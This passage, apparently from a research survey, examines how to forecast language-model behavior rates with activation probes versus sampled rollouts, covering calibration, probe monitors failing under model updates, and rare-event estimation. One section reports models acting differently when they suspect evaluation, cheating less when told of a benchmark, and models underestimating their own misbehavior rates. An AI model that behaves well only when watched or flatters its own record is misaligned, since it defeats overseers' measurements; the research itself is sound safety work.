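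*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) measured how many samples it takes to match a probe's accuracy. A model predicted the next number in a series, and a probe on its activations had about the same error as the mean of 20 to 25 sampled predictions. This is encouraging, but the paper measured error against the true next number, so it tested how well each method predicted the series, not how closely the probe matched the model's own average prediction.

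### Classifiers that see only the prompt's text

For fixed weights, the text determines the activations, apart from rounding. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a text-only classifier could in principle learn anything a readout can. A readout that beats a simple text classifier may do so only because activations are easier to learn from than text.

The text classifier can take as input word counts or an embedding, which is a vector another network produces to summarize the system prompt, the user's message or both. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later events in a story, makes this comparison strict. It cuts the text off at exactly the character where the activations were taken, fits the probes and text classifiers by the same procedure, and requires the activations to predict better than two different embeddings of the text.

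Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a linear model on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words few prompts contain. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and sampled success rates on math-competition problems:

| Target model | Probe | TF-IDF | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
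| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe has a clear advantage, but a predictor using only the words achieves a good part of its correlation. The training set also had only 640 problems, which is few for a model that must learn each word's relevance from scratch. On coding problems, where accuracy was measured by AUROC instead of correlation, the gap between the probe and TF-IDF was usually only a few hundredths. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

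*Why2Speak* reports that probes have a similarly modest advantage over TF-IDF before the model starts reasoning and a large one afterwards. This makes sense if much of the information a probe uses at the end of the prompt is also in the prompt's text.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with a wider set of baselines for predicting whether a model's answers to a family of physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, beating TF-IDF by 0.11, a two-query check of the model by 0.09, and a language model judge by 0.28. But a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a simple measure of uncertainty, reached 0.727. With only 135 question families, the 95% interval for the probe's advantage over this predictor runs from $-0.07$ to $0.14$. Studies that omit the entropy baseline may overstate how much activations improve prediction.

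Extra training that alters the target's weights can't change a forecast made by a text classifier or from another model's activations. The test configurations should therefore include pairs with identical text but different weights.

### No Answer Needed

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison with text embeddings. It tests predictions of whether six open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, would answer questions correctly.

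Their readout, like a trait direction, is the difference between two average activations, but both averages are taken at the last token of the question, where the readout is also applied. One average covers questions the model went on to answer correctly, and the other covers questions it got wrong. They learned the direction from about 48,000 questions in TriviaQA, a general trivia dataset, then tested it without refitting on five other datasets: birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). Training on as few as 160 questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 matched the results from the full set.

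There were two kinds of baseline. Text classifiers received an OpenAI embedding of the question and learned from the same outcomes. Separately, each model stated its confidence as a percentage. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the six models:

| Test set | Activation direction | Embedding, logistic regression | Embedding, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
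| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The boosted trees, which had no access to activations, beat the direction for all six models on new questions from TriviaQA. On the next four datasets, the direction was better on average, but not in every case. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic, against 0.84 for the direction, and the embedding classifier beat the direction for Qwen2.5 7B on Olympic medals.

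Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal that the question's text lacks. The results support the claim that the activation direction transfers better than the text classifiers, but the two predictors differed in method as well as input. The direction is a difference of averages, which has little room to overfit, while the text classifiers were more flexible. A difference of averages computed on the text embeddings might have transferred better than those classifiers did.

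On GSM8K, every method performed close to chance. The activations still contain some relevant information, since a direction learned from GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the one learned from trivia. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on math problems also did well on math. So a readout of success on factual questions doesn't transfer to multi-step problems, though it does transfer to sums like 5 plus 2. An operator might see a similar failure when applying a readout trained on customer-service prompts to a coding agent.

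These labels come from one answer per question at temperature zero, so the experiment measures how well the methods rank questions by outcome and does not give a break-even sample size.

### Forecasting from one finished run

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, start from more information than a prompt. Their forecaster receives one complete run of a reasoning model, with the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and predicts one of two things:

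- *Rerun consistency* is the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. If 7 of 10 runs agree, each of those seven has a label of 6/9, the share of the other runs that match it.
- *Counterfactual sensitivity* is how much the answer depends on one piece of the prompt. If an answer appears in 9 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 after the removal of one piece of evidence, that piece has a sensitivity of $(0.9-0.3)/0.9 = 0.67$.

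The forecaster is a copy of the target model with a small prediction network on top, and training adjusts all of its weights. Levy and colleagues tested it on factual claims, logic puzzles and math word problems. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without training on the task, and with OLMo-3-7B-Think, the main target model, reading its own runs. The table shows rank correlations for that target, including some reduced versions of the forecaster:

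| Predictor | Changed inputs | Reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| OLMo reading its own run (better of two formats) | 0.226 | 0.159 |
| Forecaster that sees only the prompt | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Frozen OLMo, only the top network trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |
| Same architecture, random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |

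The forecaster's advantage on reruns is large but uneven. On logic puzzles, it scored 0.627, against 0.245 for the better of the two text-only predictors. On factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead, 0.607 to 0.580, and no predictor did well on math problems. The forecaster also depended on having trained on similar material. When a dataset was held out, the forecaster's correlations for reruns on it were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.01 before any fine-tuning on that dataset.

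The lower rows matter more for a prompt-time readout. Removing the reasoning and the answer cut the rerun correlation from about 0.57 to 0.35, which suggests that much of the information appears only as the model works. The version with a frozen OLMo is the closest to a readout of the target's own activations. It predicted reruns no better than a network that started from random weights and learned everything from the text of the training runs. Levy and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences mean little, but this result is a reason not to assume that a readout's accuracy comes from the target's internal state.

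The baselines didn't include rerunning the model a few times. Levy and colleagues rule out resampling as too compute-intensive at deployment. That may be right for decisions about single queries, but an operator checking a new configuration before launch can usually do ten reruns.

### Whether models predict themselves better than outsiders do

A model could be the best forecaster of its own behavior if it had access to its tendencies that outsiders lack. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the usual test, which is whether a model predicts its own outputs better than an equally informed external model does.

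The strongest evidence on behavior rates is negative. Blandfort and Pawar measured nine kinds of behavior, including sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking policy while using tools. They tested nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each behavior had many conditions. For sycophancy, a condition was an academic subject, and its rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates:

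| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

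Removing the model from the question did not make the predictions worse. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did. When given its own measured rates under other conditions, a model scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 from the same record. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Given only a description, they estimated their own rates 0.15 lower on average for behaviors where a high rate is harmful. An operator who asks a model how often it will misbehave is therefore likely to get an underestimate.

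Other experiments find an advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped other models predict that behavior more than explanations from outside models did, even when those models were stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to predict their own responses did better than other models trained to predict the same responses. It also describes the reply that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself. The overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

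Blandfort and Pawar offer a way to reconcile these results. The computation that reads a prompt may already represent the response, so a model could learn to report it, but no single computation represents a rate across many situations. If they are right, self-prediction is more promising for context rates than for configuration rates. In their experiments, training a model on a record of its own behavior helped only narrowly and changed the behavior the model was learning to predict.

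The last row of the table suggests that other models' measured rates can be a strong baseline for any readout. They correlated with the target model's rates at 0.89 for reward hacking but at $-0.09$ for one of the tool-use evaluations. A readout could therefore predict reward hacking very well without detecting anything specific to its model. That tool-use evaluation would be a much better test of a readout.

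Sampling a few rollouts is a strong baseline only if they start from the inputs that the forecast is about. When Blandfort and Pawar instead ran the target model on scenarios that another model had written from a description of the test, the resulting rates correlated with the real ones at only 0.14.

### Which comparisons are missing

Researchers have tested readouts against most of the rivals, though no single study covers them all:

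| Study | What the readout predicts | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Kortukov and colleagues | Six behaviors | Average rate, random guesses |
| He and Jiralerspong | Judged behaviors on unusual prompts | Base rate, direct probe |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Success at math and coding | Word counts, prompt length |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Correct answers | Text embeddings, stated confidence |
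| *Confidence Without Cause* | Sensitivity to shortcuts | Word counts, a judge model, two queries, entropy |
| *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* | The next number in a series | Varying numbers of samples |

These studies lack the comparison that an operator most needs. None of them held out whole system prompts and compared a readout with the first 5, 10 or 25 rollouts from each, and none compared readouts of behaviors like sycophancy with the rates guessed by a capable model that reads the system prompt. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) applies probes to models still in training, but it predicts whether they answer correctly rather than behaviors like sycophancy.

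The missing experiment is feasible with about 25,000 rollouts, each on a fresh user message. This would cover 100 held-out system prompts with about 250 rollouts per test label, which is enough to recognize a readout as accurate as a 25-rollout sample. If the forecast errors are roughly normal, 100 system prompts would estimate the break-even sample size with a standard error of about 14%, compared with 32% for 20 system prompts. The same rollouts would supply the sampling baseline, as long as the analyst scores each small sample against labels from the remaining rollouts.

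## Calibrating the forecast, and keeping it calibrated when the configuration changes

Break-even sample sizes measure a readout's accuracy on contexts like those it was trained on. An operator who rewrites the system prompt or retrains the model also needs the forecast probabilities to stay calibrated after the change, which ranking measures such as AUROC can't show.

### Good order, wrong probabilities

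Suppose a readout forecasts how often a chatbot will flatter users under four system prompts:

| System prompt | True rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecasts rank the four prompts correctly, but they average 0.50, while the true rates average 0.045. An operator using these forecasts with a limit of 0.05 would reject all four prompts, although the true rates of three are within the limit. A forecast of 0.045 for every prompt would be right on average but useless for choosing between them.

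*Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Among contexts with a forecast of 0.2, about 20% of rollouts should show the behavior. A *reliability curve* checks this directly. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of its rollouts that showed the behavior. A calibrated readout's points lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

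$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar f_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ rollouts fall in bin $b$, $\bar f_b$ is their average forecast, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that show the behavior.

Two other measures score each rollout separately and average the results. If $y$ is 1 when the rollout shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, they are

$$\text{Brier} = (f-y)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = -y\log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

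Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasting the true probability gets the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast ties with it. The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper, and lower is better for both. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecast of zero can get a better expected score than the true rate.

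All of these measures can make a bad forecast of an uncommon behavior look good:

- With ten equal bins, every forecast below 0.1 lands in the same one. Suppose half the contexts have a rate of 0.001 and a forecast of 0.06, and the other half have the reverse. The ECE is zero, although the forecasts are backwards.
- At a true rate of 0.001, a forecast of 0.01 is ten times too high, but it raises the expected Brier score only from 0.0010 to 0.0011.
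- The log score reacts more strongly and rises by 85% in the same case. But it depends on a handful of positives. A test of 1,000 rollouts at that rate contains none 37% of the time, and then a forecast of zero gets a perfect score.
- A reliability curve squeezes all the rare cases into one corner. A bin with 3 positives in 1,000 rollouts has a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.009, so its point could be well off the diagonal by chance.

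### A probe that kept its ranking and lost its calibration

The clearest measured case is a change of language. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 math problems from English into nine languages and sampled five answers to each version from eight model configurations. They trained linear probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict how often the model would succeed. Qwen3-4B's success rate ranged from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili.

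The table shows results for that model, averaged over the nine other languages. All three kinds of probe had the same number of training prompts.

| Probe's training data | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| All ten languages | 0.741 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| The language of the test | 0.758 | 0.183 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranks problems almost as well as a probe trained in the test language, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is four times as large. The real ratio is probably larger, because sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated probe a nonzero ECE. With 450 test problems per language spread over ten bins, noise alone could plausibly account for most of the 0.031 ECE of the probe trained in the test language.

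Paganelli and colleagues then rescaled the English probe's forecasts using labeled data from all ten languages, which lowered the ECE only to 0.099. A single rescaling can correct the average distortion, but it can't fit every language, because the same forecast corresponded to different success rates in different languages. An operator who recalibrates a readout on data pooled from several system prompts would run into the same problem.

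### Three ways to recalibrate

Logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling, stretches and shifts the forecast's log-odds:

$$f' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(f) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(f) = \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

A logistic regression on fresh labeled rollouts gives $a$ and $b$. The forecasts keep their order as long as $a$ is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this to probabilities stated by seven language models. It fits the map on half of the cases and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves, so no case is used to correct its own forecast. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four models without special training, and ranking barely changed.

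Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. It sorts the rollouts by forecast and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed rate drops as the forecast rises. Each remaining group's observed rate becomes the new forecast. The method can correct oddly shaped errors, but it is risky for uncommon behaviors because the lowest group may contain no positives, which would make its new forecast zero.

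The third method corrects for a changed base rate, the overall share of rollouts with the behavior. If the share was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ now, then

$$\text{logit}(f') = \text{logit}(f) + \text{logit}(\pi') - \text{logit}(\pi)$$

This is logistic rescaling with $a = 1$ and a known $b$. It is exact if only the proportion of positives has changed, while the distribution of forecasts within each class has stayed the same.

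The number of fresh rollouts depends mainly on how many positives they contain. To estimate a rate's log-odds with a standard error of 0.2, which for a low rate means an error of about 20%, takes $25/(p(1-p))$ rollouts, each from a fresh input. The other rows of the table extend this calculation and are rough:

| Method | Rollouts at a 30% rate | Rollouts at a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | 120 | 860 |
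| Logistic rescaling, log-odds of forecasts widely spread (standard deviation 1) | 120 | 860 |
| Logistic rescaling, narrowly spread (standard deviation 0.5) | 480 | 3,400 |
| Isotonic regression with five steps | at least 600 | at least 4,300 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers, cites work in which 50 labeled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. That is believable for common outcomes, but for an outcome that occurs in 3% of rollouts, a sample of 50 will contain no positives 22% of the time.

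The fresh rollouts must come from the new configuration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rescaled classifiers of satellite images using clear images, then tested them under heavy cloud. For one model, the rescaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403.

### Moving a probe from a 30% rate to a 3% rate

Suppose a probe gives only two forecasts, high and low, and 30% of training rollouts showed the behavior. The probe gave the high forecast to 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, which is 240 positives and 70 negatives per 1,000 training rollouts. The calibrated value of the high forecast is therefore $240/310 = 0.774$. The low forecast covered the other 60 positives and 630 negatives, so its calibrated value is $60/690 = 0.087$.

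The operator now moves the probe to a configuration with a 3% rate, and the probe still separates positives from negatives exactly as well. Its AUROC is 0.85 in both configurations. But 1,000 rollouts now contain 30 positives and 970 negatives:

| Forecast | Positives | Negatives | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.774) | 24 | 97 | 0.198 |
| Low (0.087) | 6 | 873 | 0.007 |

The forecasts average 0.170, nearly six times the true rate, and the ECE is 0.14. Although the probe has a respectable AUROC, its Brier score is 0.071, worse than the 0.030 it would get by forecasting zero every time.

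The correction multiplies the odds by $(0.03/0.97)/(0.3/0.7) = 0.072$. A forecast of 0.774 has odds of 3.43, which the correction lowers to 0.247, or a probability of 0.198. The low forecast becomes 0.007. Both forecasts now match the observed rates, and the Brier score falls to 0.025.

The operator may be able to estimate the new rate without judging any rollouts. The probe gives a high forecast for 12.1% of the new cases. If it still does so for 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, the rate $\theta$ satisfies $0.121 = 0.8\theta + 0.1(1-\theta)$, so $\theta = 0.03$. This is the same correction used for judge errors, applied to the probe. It needs only a prefill for each context, but 1,000 contexts give a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.005 from judging 1,000 rollouts.

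The correction also assumes that only the mix of positives and negatives has changed. Suppose the new system prompt mentions flattery, and this alone makes the probe give a high forecast for 20% of negatives instead of 10%. The estimated base rate would then be 0.169, although the true rate is still 0.03. Even with the right base rate, the corrected high forecast would be 0.198, but the observed rate among those cases would be 0.110. An analyst who judged a few hundred rollouts would see the error in the base rate immediately, but would see the error in the high forecast only by checking those cases separately.

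### Which changes break calibration

Different changes to the configuration affect the activations, the behavior, or both.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the prompt activations, so the forecast stays the same. The actual rate of the behavior can still change, as it did when Angell and colleagues compared greedy answers with randomly sampled ones. The operator must therefore recalibrate for each decoding setting or give the readout the setting as an extra input.

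Changing the judge can change the measured rate of a behavior even when the model's activations and answers stay the same. Suppose the true rate is 3% and both judges have 90% sensitivity, but the old one has 99% specificity and the new one 95%. The flagged share rises from 3.7% to 7.6%, so a readout calibrated to the old judge predicts only about half the new flagged share. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes mostly gave lower probabilities than the GPT-4o judge's labels warranted, which could be an error of the probes or of the judge. Recalibrating to a new judge is easy because it can relabel stored rollouts.

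Rewording the input changes the activations, which can weaken a probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether models would answer textbook-style medical questions correctly. On questions in three other styles, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. But in *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe for errors in keeping track of details kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. With two changes at once, it kept the advantage in five of the six. A probe can have this advantage without giving correct probabilities, though.

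Changes to the weights are the best-studied kind of configuration change, but the evidence comes from probes that detect properties of a prompt, such as harmfulness, rather than probes that forecast behavior. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes trained on two models and applied them to modified versions of those models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the area under the curve by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Probes for private information degraded most. Training new probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but along a different direction.

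A model update may shift a probe's scores even when it barely changes how they rank prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a harmfulness probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. When Mistral-7B's instruction-tuned version replaced the base model, the probe flagged 15% of harmless prompts, though its AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Another Mistral update cut the share of harmful prompts flagged from 74% to 37%. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

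Shire and Kim also come closest to testing a new system prompt or chat template. Three of their updates changed the template or the default system text along with the weights. After these updates, the probe flagged harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts 2.4, 5.2 and 10.4 times as often. It is unknown how much of the increase came from the text rather than the weights.

Both papers offer repairs that need no new labels. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the false alarm rate back to its target. Duan mapped the new activations back onto the old ones and repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Neither repair works for forecasts of behavior. A harmful prompt is still harmful after an update, so its old label stays valid. But the update may have changed how often the model flatters people, and only rollouts from the new model can show that change.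 Mapping the new activations back would restore the forecast for the old model.

### When the model treats the test as a test

All the repairs so far assume that sampled rates are the right target, but they may not be if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider the question without acting on it, but Anthropic's system card for the model connects such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Cheema objects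 that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test conversations as tests, it misbehaves in 1.9% of test conversations. If it classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it misbehaves in about 9.6% of real conversations, five times the rate in testing. A probe trained on the test rollouts learns the lower rate. Its reliability curve can still look perfect on held-out test rollouts, because they have the same bias.

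peralice (2026) reports an effect of this size in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The study gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of rollouts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative and comes from one task. Hobbhahn (2025) similarly reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, in experiments at Apollo Research, suppressing test awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior.

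Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in evaluations and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. So there is no standard factor for correcting test labels.

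A better option is to collect labels from contexts that look like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a new model continues anonymized conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI used this method to register forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reports that the realistic contexts seem to reduce test awareness considerably. These conversations could supply both the training contexts and the labels for a readout.

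### What counting avoids

A Wilson interval computed from fresh rollouts doesn't depend on any training distribution, so after a change of weights, template or temperature, the operator can sample again and get an interval as valid as the previous one. However, the interval covers only the inputs and conversation turns that were sampled, and judge errors and test awareness distort a count from rollouts as much as they distort a forecast.

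The 860 rollouts used to recalibrate a probe for a behavior that occurs 3% of the time also estimate that rate directly, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. An operator who wants only one configuration's overall rate can therefore count how often the behavior occurs in those rollouts, and gains nothing by recalibrating the probe. The probe is useful if the operator wants to know which contexts make the behavior more likely, or if one calibration works for many configurations. Only a test on configurations left entirely out of the calibration can show that it works for many.

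Without such a test, a readout may err in the same direction every time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a model's success rate in ten samples was clearly closer to its true accuracy than a probe's average over ten samples. Averaging more probe readings helped little, because the probe's error was mostly bias. A rate counted from rollouts does keep getting more accurate as rollouts are added. In the example of the moved probe, the uncorrected forecast overestimated a 3% rate by 14 percentage points, so by the break-even formula it is about as accurate as a count from between one and two rollouts.

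## Estimating rare behaviors with fewer samples

The rarer a behavior is, the more rollouts it takes to estimate its rate by counting. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes a hundred million rollouts. Several research groups use far fewer. Some sample from a distribution in which the behavior is common and correct the estimate for the change, and others measure the behavior where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare.

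Small tests miss a lot of rare behavior. When Angell and colleagues replaced one greedy answer per harmful request with 10,000 random ones, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. A request with a harmful-answer rate of 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, but only a 1% chance in 100. The 10,000-answer test took 3.1 million rollouts per model, and for a request with a rate of 0.00001, it would still find no harmful answer 90% of the time.

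### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a second distribution $q$, called the *proposal*, in which the behavior is more common. Each rollout gets a weight, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i; c), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}$$

Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, which the two models compute anyway. The target's must reflect the temperature used in deployment. The estimate is unbiased because $q$ cancels when we take the average:

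$$\sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x; c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x; c) = r(c)$$

This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every positive answer the target can produce.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the target shows the behavior with probability 0.001. The proposal shows it half the time, so each positive rollout gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 48 of 100 rollouts are positive, the estimate is $0.48 \times 0.002 = 0.00096$. Its standard error is 0.0001, or 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 rollouts to reach the same standard error.

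A bad proposal can make things worse than plain sampling. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(\bar w - r)}{n}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the positive answers that the target itself would write. Under plain sampling every weight is 1, which gives the usual binomial formula. The variance is zero if the proposal writes only positive answers, in the same proportions as the target. It is large if the target writes some positive answers that the proposal hardly ever does.

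For example, suppose the behavior has two forms, each with a probability of 0.0005 under the target. The proposal produces the first form half the time but the second only once in 10,000 rollouts. A run of 100 rollouts will usually contain only the first form and give an estimate near 0.0005, half the true rate. That run's standard error is about 0.00005, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong. About one run in a hundred contains a rollout of the second form, whose weight is 5, which adds 0.05 to the estimate, fifty times the true rate. The average over many runs is still correct, but $\bar w$ is 2.5, so the variance is 2.5 times that of plain sampling.

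Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the log of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log of the weight over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 2, which is a factor of about seven in either direction.

### Using activations to choose where to sample

Angell and colleagues' proposal is a copy of the target model whose activations they shift during generation to make the behavior more probable. To keep the proposal close to the target, they can mix in the target's probabilities at each token. If the target's share is $\alpha$, no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. They can also switch to the target after the first few tokens, so that later tokens leave the weight unchanged. They choose the settings in a pilot run on 10% of the requests, then use the same proposal for all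 the requests.

Most estimates from 1,000 proposal rollouts were close to the rates counted in 10,000 plain rollouts. Overall, proposal sampling reportedly matched the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating rates on the order of 0.0001 took about 500 proposal rollouts, whereas the same number of plain rollouts would contain no event 95% of the time.

The same approach worked for sycophancy and hallucination. The experiment used 20 harmless but leading questions per trait and shifted the activations along Chen and colleagues' trait directions. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait. However, Angell and colleagues chose questions that invite the behavior, because ordinary prompts would trigger it too rarely to check the estimate against a plain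 count.

The comparison on harmful requests has the same difficulty, because it leaves out the rarest cases, those for which 10,000 plain rollouts produced no harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of plain rollouts. The estimate might be right, or the proposal might have missed the form that the harmful answer usually takes.

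This method combines activations with sampling and avoids the main weakness of a readout, which is that a badly calibrated probe gives a wrong forecast. A badly chosen trait direction increases the variance of importance sampling, but the weights still make the estimate correct on average, without calibration data.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the estimator and found no such saving. On a small story-writing model with a toxicity rate of about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, they ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. Almost half of the proposal's stories were toxic, yet the estimates had a standard deviation of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ across runs, higher than the $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ that the binomial formula gives for plain sampling. On one group of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the proposal did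 not produce harmful answers more often than the target did (2.3% compared with 2.6%). The saving seems to depend on finding a good proposal, and it's unclear how closely Liu and colleagues' search for one matched the original.

The paper's own method, Weighted Ensemble, does not alter the model. The target starts many answers at once, each with an equal weight, and pauses every few tokens. At each pause, a program groups the partial answers by how similar their activations are and gives each group about the same number of continuations. If 10 of 1,000 partial answers form an unusual group, the program might replace them with 100 copies, each with a tenth of the weight. In crowded groups, it drops some answers and raises the weights of those that remain. Each group's total weight stays the same, which keeps the final estimate unbiased however the program forms the groups. Later in the answer,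 the program groups by the judge's score instead.

On the toxic stories, the best versions did about as well as plain sampling with twice as many samples. Grouping by the judge's score throughout did worse than plain sampling, so the activations did help. But the gain was modest, and the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was still larger than the rate being estimated. Liu and colleagues also report errors as small as 1%, but only for the average of all 40 runs, measured against a reference count of about 13 events.

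Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when an operator later broadens the definition of the behavior. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues reused the same samples to estimate a looser definition of toxicity. The activation-guided versions of Weighted Ensemble were off by 1% to 2%, while Angell and colleagues' estimator was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on outputs that fit the original definition.

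### Extrapolating from a related model

Developers often have a related model in which the behavior is common, such as a version with less safety training. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, build a path between the two models by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities:

$$\text{logits}_\alpha = \alpha \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{logits}_{\text{related}}$$

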